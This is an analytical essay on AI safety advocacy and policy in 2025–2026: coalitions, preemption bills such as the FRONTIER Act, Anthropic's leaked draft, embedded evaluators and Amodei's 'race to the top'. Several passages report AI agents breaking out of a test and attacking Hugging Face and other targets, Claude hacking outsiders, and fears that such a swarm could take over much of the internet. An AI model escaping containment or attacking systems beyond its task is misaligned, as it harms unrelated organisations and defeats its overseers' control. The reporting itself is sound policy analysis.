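The most useful rule for critics is probably to name an act and say what would put it right. *The MisAnthropic Statement* doesn't do this. It tells people to reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power but makes no specific request of the company. The Center for AI Safety's announcement is better because it describes specific conduct, such as the dropped promise to pause, which Anthropic could restore or defend. Soares went further and described how the company might behave if it lived up to its ideals. A short statement can't contain that much detail, but the organisers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* could have published a list of demands beside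 it. They would have lost signatories, because Verdon and Tegmark would want different things.

Critics can also distinguish a measure that is too weak from one that does harm, as the Open Philanthropy staff member suggested. A critic can show that a safety policy is too weak by pointing to a danger it doesn't cover, but to show that it does harm, the critic has to show that it displaced something better, such as a law that would otherwise have passed.

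A simple ban on discussing motives would go too far. Whether Anthropic will keep a costly promise depends partly on what its leaders want and what its shareholders will tolerate, and regulators need to consider both. Critics can usually discuss motives by citing public facts, such as the fact that investors expect a return on $81 billion, without claiming to know that anyone is lying. They should also disclose their own interests, including any stake in a rival company or wish to attract the same donors.

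Sending a draft criticism to its target a few days before publication would catch factual errors and usually do little harm, except when the critic fears retaliation, as a former employee or small grantee might. Funders could reduce that fear by stating in writing that grantees may criticise Anthropic or the funder itself without risking their grants, and then by renewing the grant of someone who has criticised either. If unnamed groups are keeping quiet for the reasons Hendrycks gives, some of them should then speak up.

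## How broad the coalition should be

Most people who dislike AI worry about something other than extinction, such as their jobs, their children, police surveillance, companies that train models on their work without permission, or a new data centre near their home. A big-tent coalition would unite these people and the AI safety movement behind shared demands. It could give the movement far more supporters, but they would expect help with their own problems in return.

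### Sharing a demand, a message or an organisation

Groups can ask for the same decision, give the same reasons for it, or merge into one organisation with common leaders, staff and money. Suppose a union, a children's charity and an AI safety group all want a governor to sign a bill that makes AI companies publish their safety tests. If they share only that demand, the union can talk about automated firing, the charity about chatbots and self-harm, and the safety group about loss of control. If they also want a shared message, they need a reason all three believe, such as that nobody should trust AI companies to check their own products, and they would probably leave out extinction. If they merge, one board has to decide whether next year's money goes to chatbots or to loss of control.

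The more closely groups work together, the harder it is for them to separate. An ally in a single campaign can leave after the vote, but a merged organisation whose members fall out over priorities has to divide its staff and donors.

### The case for joining forces

Alex McCoy of Humans First argues that persuasion alone will never match the AI industry's money and political influence. He told Transformer that safety advocates need allies with power of their own, and that conversations about extinction among rich technologists won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres might. McCoy calls these concerns symptoms of a disease, which in his view is a small set of investors and executives whom nobody holds to account. He sees the AI safety movement as fighting the same disease from another side. He also thinks a movement should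 recruit the people a problem hurts most, because they will fight hardest.

John Sherman says extinction is his main worry, but that advocates have to take "side roads" to reach that topic. He wants them to start with people who already worry about their children or data centres.

Polls partly support the case for a broad coalition. In an NBC News poll that Transformer cites, AI had a worse net rating among American voters than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 Seismic poll, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Supporters of a broad coalition conclude that safety groups need allies to get extinction risk onto the political agenda at all. The same result also suggests that safety groups could be weak inside a coalition, because members who had to drop one demand to get a bill passed would probably drop the one that voters care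 about least.

### The London march

A march in London in early 2026 brought many of these concerns together. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new British group whose founders are a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that about 300 people were there at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. Either figure is tiny for a London protest, but PauseAI had attracted only a few dozen people the previous summer.

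The marchers walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators came because they believed AI companies were copying their work, and many others brought up data centres and water. One marcher doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but still worried about human extinction.

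Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that people with all these concerns had reached the same conclusion, "slow down". But a minister couldn't turn that into law without choosing between the organisers. PauseAI wants a treaty to pause frontier development. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about AI development, and an assembly might decide against a pause. One musician on the march suggested licensing the legitimate uses of AI, which could leave companies free to train more powerful models. These differences did little harm on the day because nobody was offering the marchers a specific law.

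### What a broad coalition can cost

Leicht's fear that popular complaints will crowd out extinction risk applies even more to a formal coalition, because its members have to bargain over what to ask for. He thinks popular causes, such as data centre moratoriums and child safety laws, don't necessarily make good policy. Even a good law may not reduce extinction risk. An age limit for chatbots, for instance, would do nothing about a dangerous model that a company runs only internally.

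Breadth is also less useful to people who think only drastic measures would work. A treaty with China to halt frontier development would require large sacrifices for years. If politicians had voted for it mainly to please unions and artists, they might abandon it once those groups were satisfied. Advocates who want such a treaty therefore have reason to spend their time explaining superintelligence, even if few people listen.

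Allies can also agree for incompatible reasons. Several London marchers thought people mostly use AI for frivolous things, such as making memes, and doubted it would ever justify its costs. The AI safety movement fears that AI will become extremely capable. Both groups can support slowing AI development, but a company could win over illustrators by paying for their pictures and then use those pictures to train a more dangerous model.

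A broad coalition can reduce or worsen party polarisation, depending on who joins. If most allies come from the left, Republicans may start to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Public First Action, part of the Public First network, has tried to prevent this. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). A coalition with real support on both sides could make the subject less partisan than a small group of donors could.

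### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

People who work on AI ethics study harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. They and the AI safety movement often criticise the same companies, but the two groups have quarrelled for years.

AI ethicists and people who worry about extinction disagree partly about evidence. Researchers can interview the victims of present harms, while the case for extinction risk depends on arguments about systems nobody has built. Many ethicists also think talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful and drawing attention away from what the companies are doing now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 that regulators should focus on transparency,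 accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

The dispute is also about who gets to define the problem. Transformer quotes a Brookings Institution article arguing that most discussion of AI safety serves technology institutions and people in rich countries, and often puts abstract future scenarios ahead of harms to marginalised communities. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded the Frame Fellowship, asked how people who give him no voice could know what would benefit him.

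Safety advocates can answer that a catastrophe would also hurt the people ethicists want to protect, and that some rules serve both groups. For example, an outside auditor could test whether a model is racially biased and whether it will help someone build a biological weapon. But the groups still compete for money and for politicians' time, even when they share an opponent.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

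Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the ethicists' complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

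The experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect on public opinion, but they did not study legislatures, newsrooms or charities, and ethicists could still be right about those. Unlike a survey respondent, who can worry about both dangers, a committee with time for only one AI bill has to choose. AI safety groups also have the reverse worry, that a campaign about jobs and children will make people think less about extinction. The finding about catastrophe headlines doesn't settle whether it would.

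### How a broad alliance fought the 2025 moratorium

The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws is the best test so far of what a broad coalition can do. In May 2025, a House committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws as part of a budget bill. States had written many of the rules that mattered to critics of AI, so groups with very different concerns all stood to lose rules they cared about.

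*Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a joint letter on the National Consumer Law Center's website, defended the states' role in protecting people from AI in hiring, housing, healthcare, policing and finance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which collected more than 25,000 petitions in two weeks, warned that the moratorium could remove transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists. Each group in this alliance only had to find a state law it wanted to keep, and did not have to persuade the others that its problem was the most important.

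The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, but senators were less united than that vote suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for some laws protecting children and artists, then withdrew her support. After that compromise collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. Many Republican governors had also opposed the moratorium because it would have taken power from their states. The alliance helped, but it's impossible to say how many votes it changed.

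Supporters of preemption kept trying to block state AI laws. President Trump issued an executive order against them, and Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to a defence bill but gave up. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes a $150 million lobbying fight in which ARI, funded by donors focused on safety, was a dominant group on one side. ARI supported state laws because it expected them to pass much faster than federal ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

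### What the Great American AI Act offered

The moratorium had offered safety advocates essentially nothing in exchange for losing the state laws. The Great American AI Act, Trahan and Obernolte's draft of June 2026, would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years, but it offered a lot in return. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it would have formally established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and given it $100 million.

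Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI who works mainly on severe AI risks, thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed. It would have required frontier companies to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that states already had similar rules on paper, but the federal government could enforce them better. In Illinois, for example, AI companies will pay their own auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for those auditors. Auditors may therefore compete for customers by being lenient. The draft would have let a federal agency license auditors, set minimum standards for audits and revoke bad auditors' licences.

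Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because of its preemption clause. The clause covered any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", with exceptions for general laws and for what happens after a model's release. A state might try to avoid preemption by writing its law about the use of a model, but Bullock expected courts to look at what the law does as well as its wording. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs was in effect a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to give.

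On that reasoning, a state chatbot law could count as regulating development if companies can comply only by training their models differently. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also preempt Idaho's chatbot safety law. He worried most about the stronger laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when AI will probably be more dangerous.

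### Why ARI opposed the draft

ARI made a similar case in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), which starts from the fact that only developers have the training data and can retrain a model. An employer that buys a biased hiring system can't fix it, and a rejected applicant may be unable to prove discrimination without the developer's records. ARI made the same kind of argument about chatbots that encourage self-harm, models that imitate artists, and catastrophic risks. ARI expected the draft act to override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

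ARI wrote that it would never oppose a thoughtful federal framework simply for not going far enough, but complained that this one had no substantive requirements for model safety. That was too harsh, because the draft required audits and incident reports. Still, Bullock agreed that enforcement was a weak point, because the draft didn't make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate.

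The advertisements were much cruder. One followed footage of 1960s civil rights marches with a warning that "AI oligarchs" wanted to roll back civil rights and that Trahan was taking their side. *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* called the ads ludicrous and reported that ARI had spent at least $100,000 on them.

MacKenzie announced the campaign in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* on a Monday, three days before the sponsors released their draft. Trahan had already said she was working on a preemption bill, and ARI was trying to get her to leave preemption out. This partly explains why the ads didn't mention the safety provisions, though ARI's statement after the release, MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, didn't praise them either.

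ARI had been petitioning against preemption since May with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode, Design It For Us and local chapters of the progressive group Indivisible. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "a disastrous proposal". Union leaders, civil rights campaigners and child safety advocates spoke at a press conference ARI hosted, according to ARI's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives in Trahan's own state were also pushing back.

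### Whether the alliance ruled out a deal

Leicht thinks the alliance that fought the moratorium, which ranged from Democratic activists to right-wing populists, could not have accepted the draft's bargain. Bullock's article is the best evidence that the alliance wasn't the only obstacle. He cared mainly about catastrophic risk and badly wanted a federal law, but still opposed passing this draft, so a safety group with no allies to please could have reached the same conclusion. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

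The alliance probably had more influence on how ARI fought. Bullock wanted critics to help the sponsors fix the draft, but ARI would have found it awkward to promote the merits of a bill that threatened its partners' laws. Bullock agreed with Leicht that it made no sense politically to preempt popular child safety laws in exchange for a bill with no child safety provisions, but he thought the conflict was avoidable. He expected most of the AI safety community and some child safety advocates to support the bill or become neutral if preemption clearly covered only state laws on catastrophic risk.

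### Narrower bills and the leaked Anthropic draft

The sponsors moved in that direction in July 2026, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill focused on the largest frontier AI developers and on catastrophic risk, and explicitly left child safety laws and some others to the states. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill.

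ARI welcomed some of the changes but wanted more. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the federal auditing system would take years to set up. The June draft had limited preemption to three years, but the new bill set no end date for it. ARI also complained that companies would make the initial decision to release a dangerous model, and that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

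Most of these objections were about frontier safety. ARI still feared that loose drafting could affect laws protecting patients and consumers, but it said much less about workers and artists than it had in June. So exemptions can reduce an alliance's opposition, although they did not win ARI's support.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a "duty of care") and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws.

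On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving it available. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

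| Proposal in 2026 | State laws it would override | Federal power to block a model |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | No clear power to act on a bad audit |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, with no end date | The government could halt deployment |
| Senate draft, September | State AI laws | The government could block unsafe models |
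| Anthropic draft, October | Frontier AI laws, and state orders suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds | Only through a federal court |

Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of ARI's partners against preemption, said Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim did see improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including better rules on company security and on models that escape containment. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would preempt state laws.

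*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to change the bill after advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough". In his statement, which appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that lawmakers had asked what Anthropic's policy ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. Dario Amodei later conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

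By early December 2026, none of these proposals had become law. California's frontier AI law remained in force, and New York's and Illinois's were due to take effect in January.

### Blocking a bill and agreeing on one

Members of an alliance can oppose a bill for different reasons, but to support one together they must all prefer the same text to having no federal law. If five groups each have an independent 70 percent chance of preferring a particular compromise, the chance that all five do is about 17 percent. If the sponsors exempt the laws that three of the groups care about, and those three become neutral, only the other two have to agree, and the chance rises to 49 percent. The FRONTIER Act's exemptions worked roughly this way, though ARI still had objections.

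Blocking also suited safety groups because they already had some state laws to fall back on. Delay would look worse to someone who thinks those laws are nearly useless and expects superhuman AI within two years. That person might accept permanent preemption in return for an immediate federal power to stop dangerous models.

The lack of a federal law is only weak evidence that broad alliances can't agree on one. Axios reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements for companies, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition to the June draft from industry as well as labour and civil society. Narrower groups have trouble agreeing too. Anthropic's draft exempted child safety laws, and some of its fiercest critics share the company's stated worries about catastrophic risk.

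To prepare for a deal, each member of an alliance could decide which state laws it can't give up. Sponsors could then write exemptions for those laws before the advertisements start. But if a group reveals the least it would accept, sponsors may offer only that.

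## How work inside governments and companies has fared

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, so American companies work under state laws, presidential orders and their own promises. Since 2023, people who worry about AI have tried to shape the rules from inside governments and companies. To judge their record, we need to know what they wanted, what they got, whether it lasted, and what would probably have happened without them.

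### Orders, institutes and laws

| Measure | What supporters wanted | What they got | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Early warning of dangerous models | Compulsory reports to the government on the largest training runs and their safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2023 | A state body that can test frontier models | Expert staff, and access that companies grant voluntarily | Still testing models |
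| US counterpart, 2023 | A similar body in Washington | A testing centre inside NIST | Still open under a new name, with no law to protect it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Legal duties for AI developers | Requirements for adversarial testing and transparency | In force, but with some other duties postponed |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Testing before release | A voluntary arrangement for government access | In use, but unpublished |

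Transformer credits the inside game with the 2023 order, the British institute and the testing requirements in the EU law, but calls these successes fragile. The institutes have lasted better than the order. Britain's survived a change of governing party in 2024 and the American one survived Trump's return to office, though both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Institutes are harder to undo because closing one means dismissing experts whom officials have started to rely on, whereas a new president can revoke an order with a signature.

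The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so Europe would almost certainly have had some AI law without the AI safety movement. It is less certain that the law would have covered the most powerful general-purpose models, because negotiators added the duties for those models later. A 2026 amendment delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties cover uses such as hiring and are separate from the testing duties for frontier models, so people who work on AI ethics lost more from the delay than people who fear extinction from AI.

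Britain's AI Safety Institute is the best candidate for a result that wouldn't have happened without work inside government, since no country had a comparable body before and several copied it. But the United States announced its own institute within days, so another country might soon have created one if Britain hadn't.

The evidence that people from the movement shaped these measures is patchy. Paul Christiano, who in 2023 had defended company safety policies as worth having while no global pause was available, became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024. The British institute hired researchers from leading AI companies, but a former OpenAI employee doesn't necessarily belong to the AI safety movement. Transformer attributes the EU's testing requirements to "AI safety advocates working within regulatory bodies" without naming any of them or a clause they wrote. The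 link to Biden's order is mostly an assumption. The order contained measures that advocates had asked for, but by then many other people were asking for them too because of ChatGPT.

This is hard to fix because inside work is secret. An official who got a sentence into a draft usually can't say so, and a programme that places people in government has an interest in letting donors assume that those people influenced drafts.

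### The 2026 order and government testing

In June 2026 the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's order, issued its own order setting up a voluntary testing framework. Under it, companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order provided the basis for a workable system but should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and accountability to the courts.

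Within days, the government used the much blunter power of export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department halted foreign use of Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew both until 1 July. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, sees this as further evidence that companies and governments need a more stable system. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argues that companies now need permission in practice.

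The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments. If they may not, Britain's institute could lose early access to the American models it exists to test.

In 2026 the government stopped a dangerous release, as an advocate in 2023 might have wanted it to be able to do, under a president who had shown little interest in the movement's advice. This suggests that governments turn to testing once models are dangerous enough to worry them, whoever is advising. The federal testing centre may have made the change easier because it already had staff who knew how to examine a model. But the power to stop the release came from export law, and officials can use it for reasons unrelated to safety. Mowshowitz supports a power to take a model down first and argue later, but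 thinks its improvised first use permanently damaged relations with US allies.

### Safety teams and written promises

Safety researchers at AI companies want computing power, time before releases and a say in decisions. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and moved to Anthropic.

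In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. If the report is right, staff saw the danger but couldn't get executives to act on it.

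A published safety policy should give such warnings more force, because the company has said in advance what it will do, but the company can also withdraw it. Anthropic promised in September 2023 to stop if its safeguards weren't ready, and dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

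Nathan Calvin of Encode also criticises a second document, Anthropic's frontier compliance framework. He says that Anthropic was the first company to add a weaker framework of this kind alongside its main safety policy, and that the framework has no binding rules on internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model. Internal use matters more as AI does more AI research, because a model that nobody outside the company has tested could help to build its successor.

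OpenAI published a policy similar to Anthropic's in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Two Anthropics* points out that this doesn't prove Anthropic caused the other policies, because the companies faced the same regulatory pressure. In May 2024, for example, 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish such policies.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

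In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted them to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Without such checks, no company could verify that a competitor was keeping a promise to slow down.

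Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had this access. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

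Anthropic compares the METR staff to examiners whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't send its examiners away, and the agency that employs them can punish the bank. METR can't punish Anthropic, and Anthropic could end the arrangement, as it ended its promise to pause. Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would prevent Anthropic from removing them.

There are early signs that METR's judgement is independent. According to Mowshowitz, it questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low. A harder test of independence will come when evaluators think a company should delay a profitable model.

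OpenAI followed Anthropic within about two months, but Anthropic's example was only one of the pressures on it. The attack on Hugging Face had embarrassed OpenAI in particular. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact that includes outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had predicted in 2023 that companies under enough public pressure would invite outside testing to quiet their critics, and the events of 2026 fit her prediction at least as well as they fit Anthropic's account.

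### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei's reason for building frontier AI at a company that fears it is what he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he means a careful company can improve its competitors' behaviour, not that it should build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says competitors can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Its responsible practices also attract the best researchers, so other companies have to match those practices.

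He gives the most detail about recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks people underestimate this effect because it happens quietly and nobody directs it.

Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company can do more to raise its competitors' standards but also speeds up the field. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he expects great benefits, especially in medicine. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

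Whether Anthropic's strategy reduces risk depends on how much it improves safeguards and how much it speeds up the industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without Anthropic the industry would reach dangerous AI in five years, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. By setting an example, Anthropic improves everyone's safeguards and cuts the risk to 15 percent, but it also adds competition that brings the date forward, and each lost year of preparation adds four percentage points. If the date moves up by one year, the risk is 19 percent, slightly lower than without Anthropic; if it moves up by 18 months, the risk is 21 percent, slightly higher. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

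### The exchange with Nathan Calvin

On 19 October 2026, Calvin wrote that Anthropic had still not engaged with the central criticism of its leaked draft bill. His underlying question was what kind of company Anthropic is, and he listed nine things that fitted badly with its reputation. Amodei replied two days later in a post that had more than 800,000 views by that afternoon, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

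| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips and $500 billion in computing deals. Claude leads 26 percent of AI development tasks, and the company spends heavily on speeding up AI research. | These are ordinary business and began before his call for a slowdown. |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and added the weaker compliance framework. | The company needed flexibility. |
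| It told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, said "you can't do safety from second place", and circulated the draft bill. | The company could have handled these better. |

Amodei also listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but limited them to a small group working on cyber defence until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready and it released them generally. Amodei thinks the company gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting. The other decisions included using strict safeguards against biological weapons, supporting California's frontier AI law and export controls, refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and giving 5 percent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

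Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive and doesn't regard them as a cynical scheme, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Amodei's list is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make expensive decisions for the sake of safety, but much weaker evidence of a race to the top, which also requires competitors to follow.

In two of his examples, they seem to have done the opposite. Amodei says that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it, so the safeguards have put Anthropic at a disadvantage as well as setting a standard. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic continued. The Mythos delay also gained limited time. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

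Embedded evaluators are a better example for Amodei, since OpenAI did adopt them. So far the evidence for the recruitment effect is mainly his own account. His case would be stronger if candidates who turned down other companies, or managers at those companies, described which practices changed as a result and when.

### Slowing down while ahead

If Anthropic has to lead to influence the race, how it uses its lead matters a great deal. In November 2026 it promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei proposes a law requiring a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days.

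Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks almost worthless. He compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic needs to stop but has offered only to slow to about 85. A few weeks before the promise, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

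The defence is that a company can't wait long by itself. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic probably has improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects it to have less than a month's lead when it wants to stop and work on alignment. On that estimate, a 60-day wait would put it behind. This is a good argument for the law Amodei wants, because a law would make everyone wait. But it also weakens the main reason for leading, since a lead of a few weeks gives a careful company very little time for safety work.

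### Speaking out from inside

Employees can also use their position to address the public. A total of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress until no one can understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that research.

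The headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates the letter it reports on. The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow down, but didn't ask anyone to do so yet. The request was modest enough for senior people to sign, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the letter was hardly a staff protest against employers. In a comment beside the letter, John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he wanted companies to start designing tools for slowing down without waiting for the government.

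The US government has not announced the effort requested in the letter. In September it agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small step in the same direction, but there is no evidence that the letter prompted it.

### Coxon's resignation and the September calls

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and said that the people building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company and stayed, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk above 10 percent within ten years. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits the resignation with drawing attention to AI safety.

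Days later, Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed with him. Amodei said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate the development of its successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling advanced models from the weak ones of that time. He compared using those models for such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

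Supporters of the 2023 pause can reply that they wanted time for laws and treaties as well as for experiments, and that governments could have negotiated over verification without any advanced model to study. If such talks take years, waiting until the models were instructive used up time that could have gone to negotiating.

The timing is weak evidence that Coxon's resignation achieved what years of quiet persuasion had not. Amodei gives the agents and the speed of progress as his reasons, and a 3,800-word essay with a three-step plan probably took more than a few days to prepare. The resignation may have made it easier for other executives to agree in public, or harder for them to stay silent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed the warning about commercial races but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning this one, and asked whether the industry should be policing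 itself at all.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

In October, Yoshua Bengio asked employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026). He argues that their work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says he played down the dangers of his own research for years because he loved the work, and suggests that these employees may be doing the same. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had resigned themselves to the race and kept their heads down, even when they thought it might well spiral out of control.

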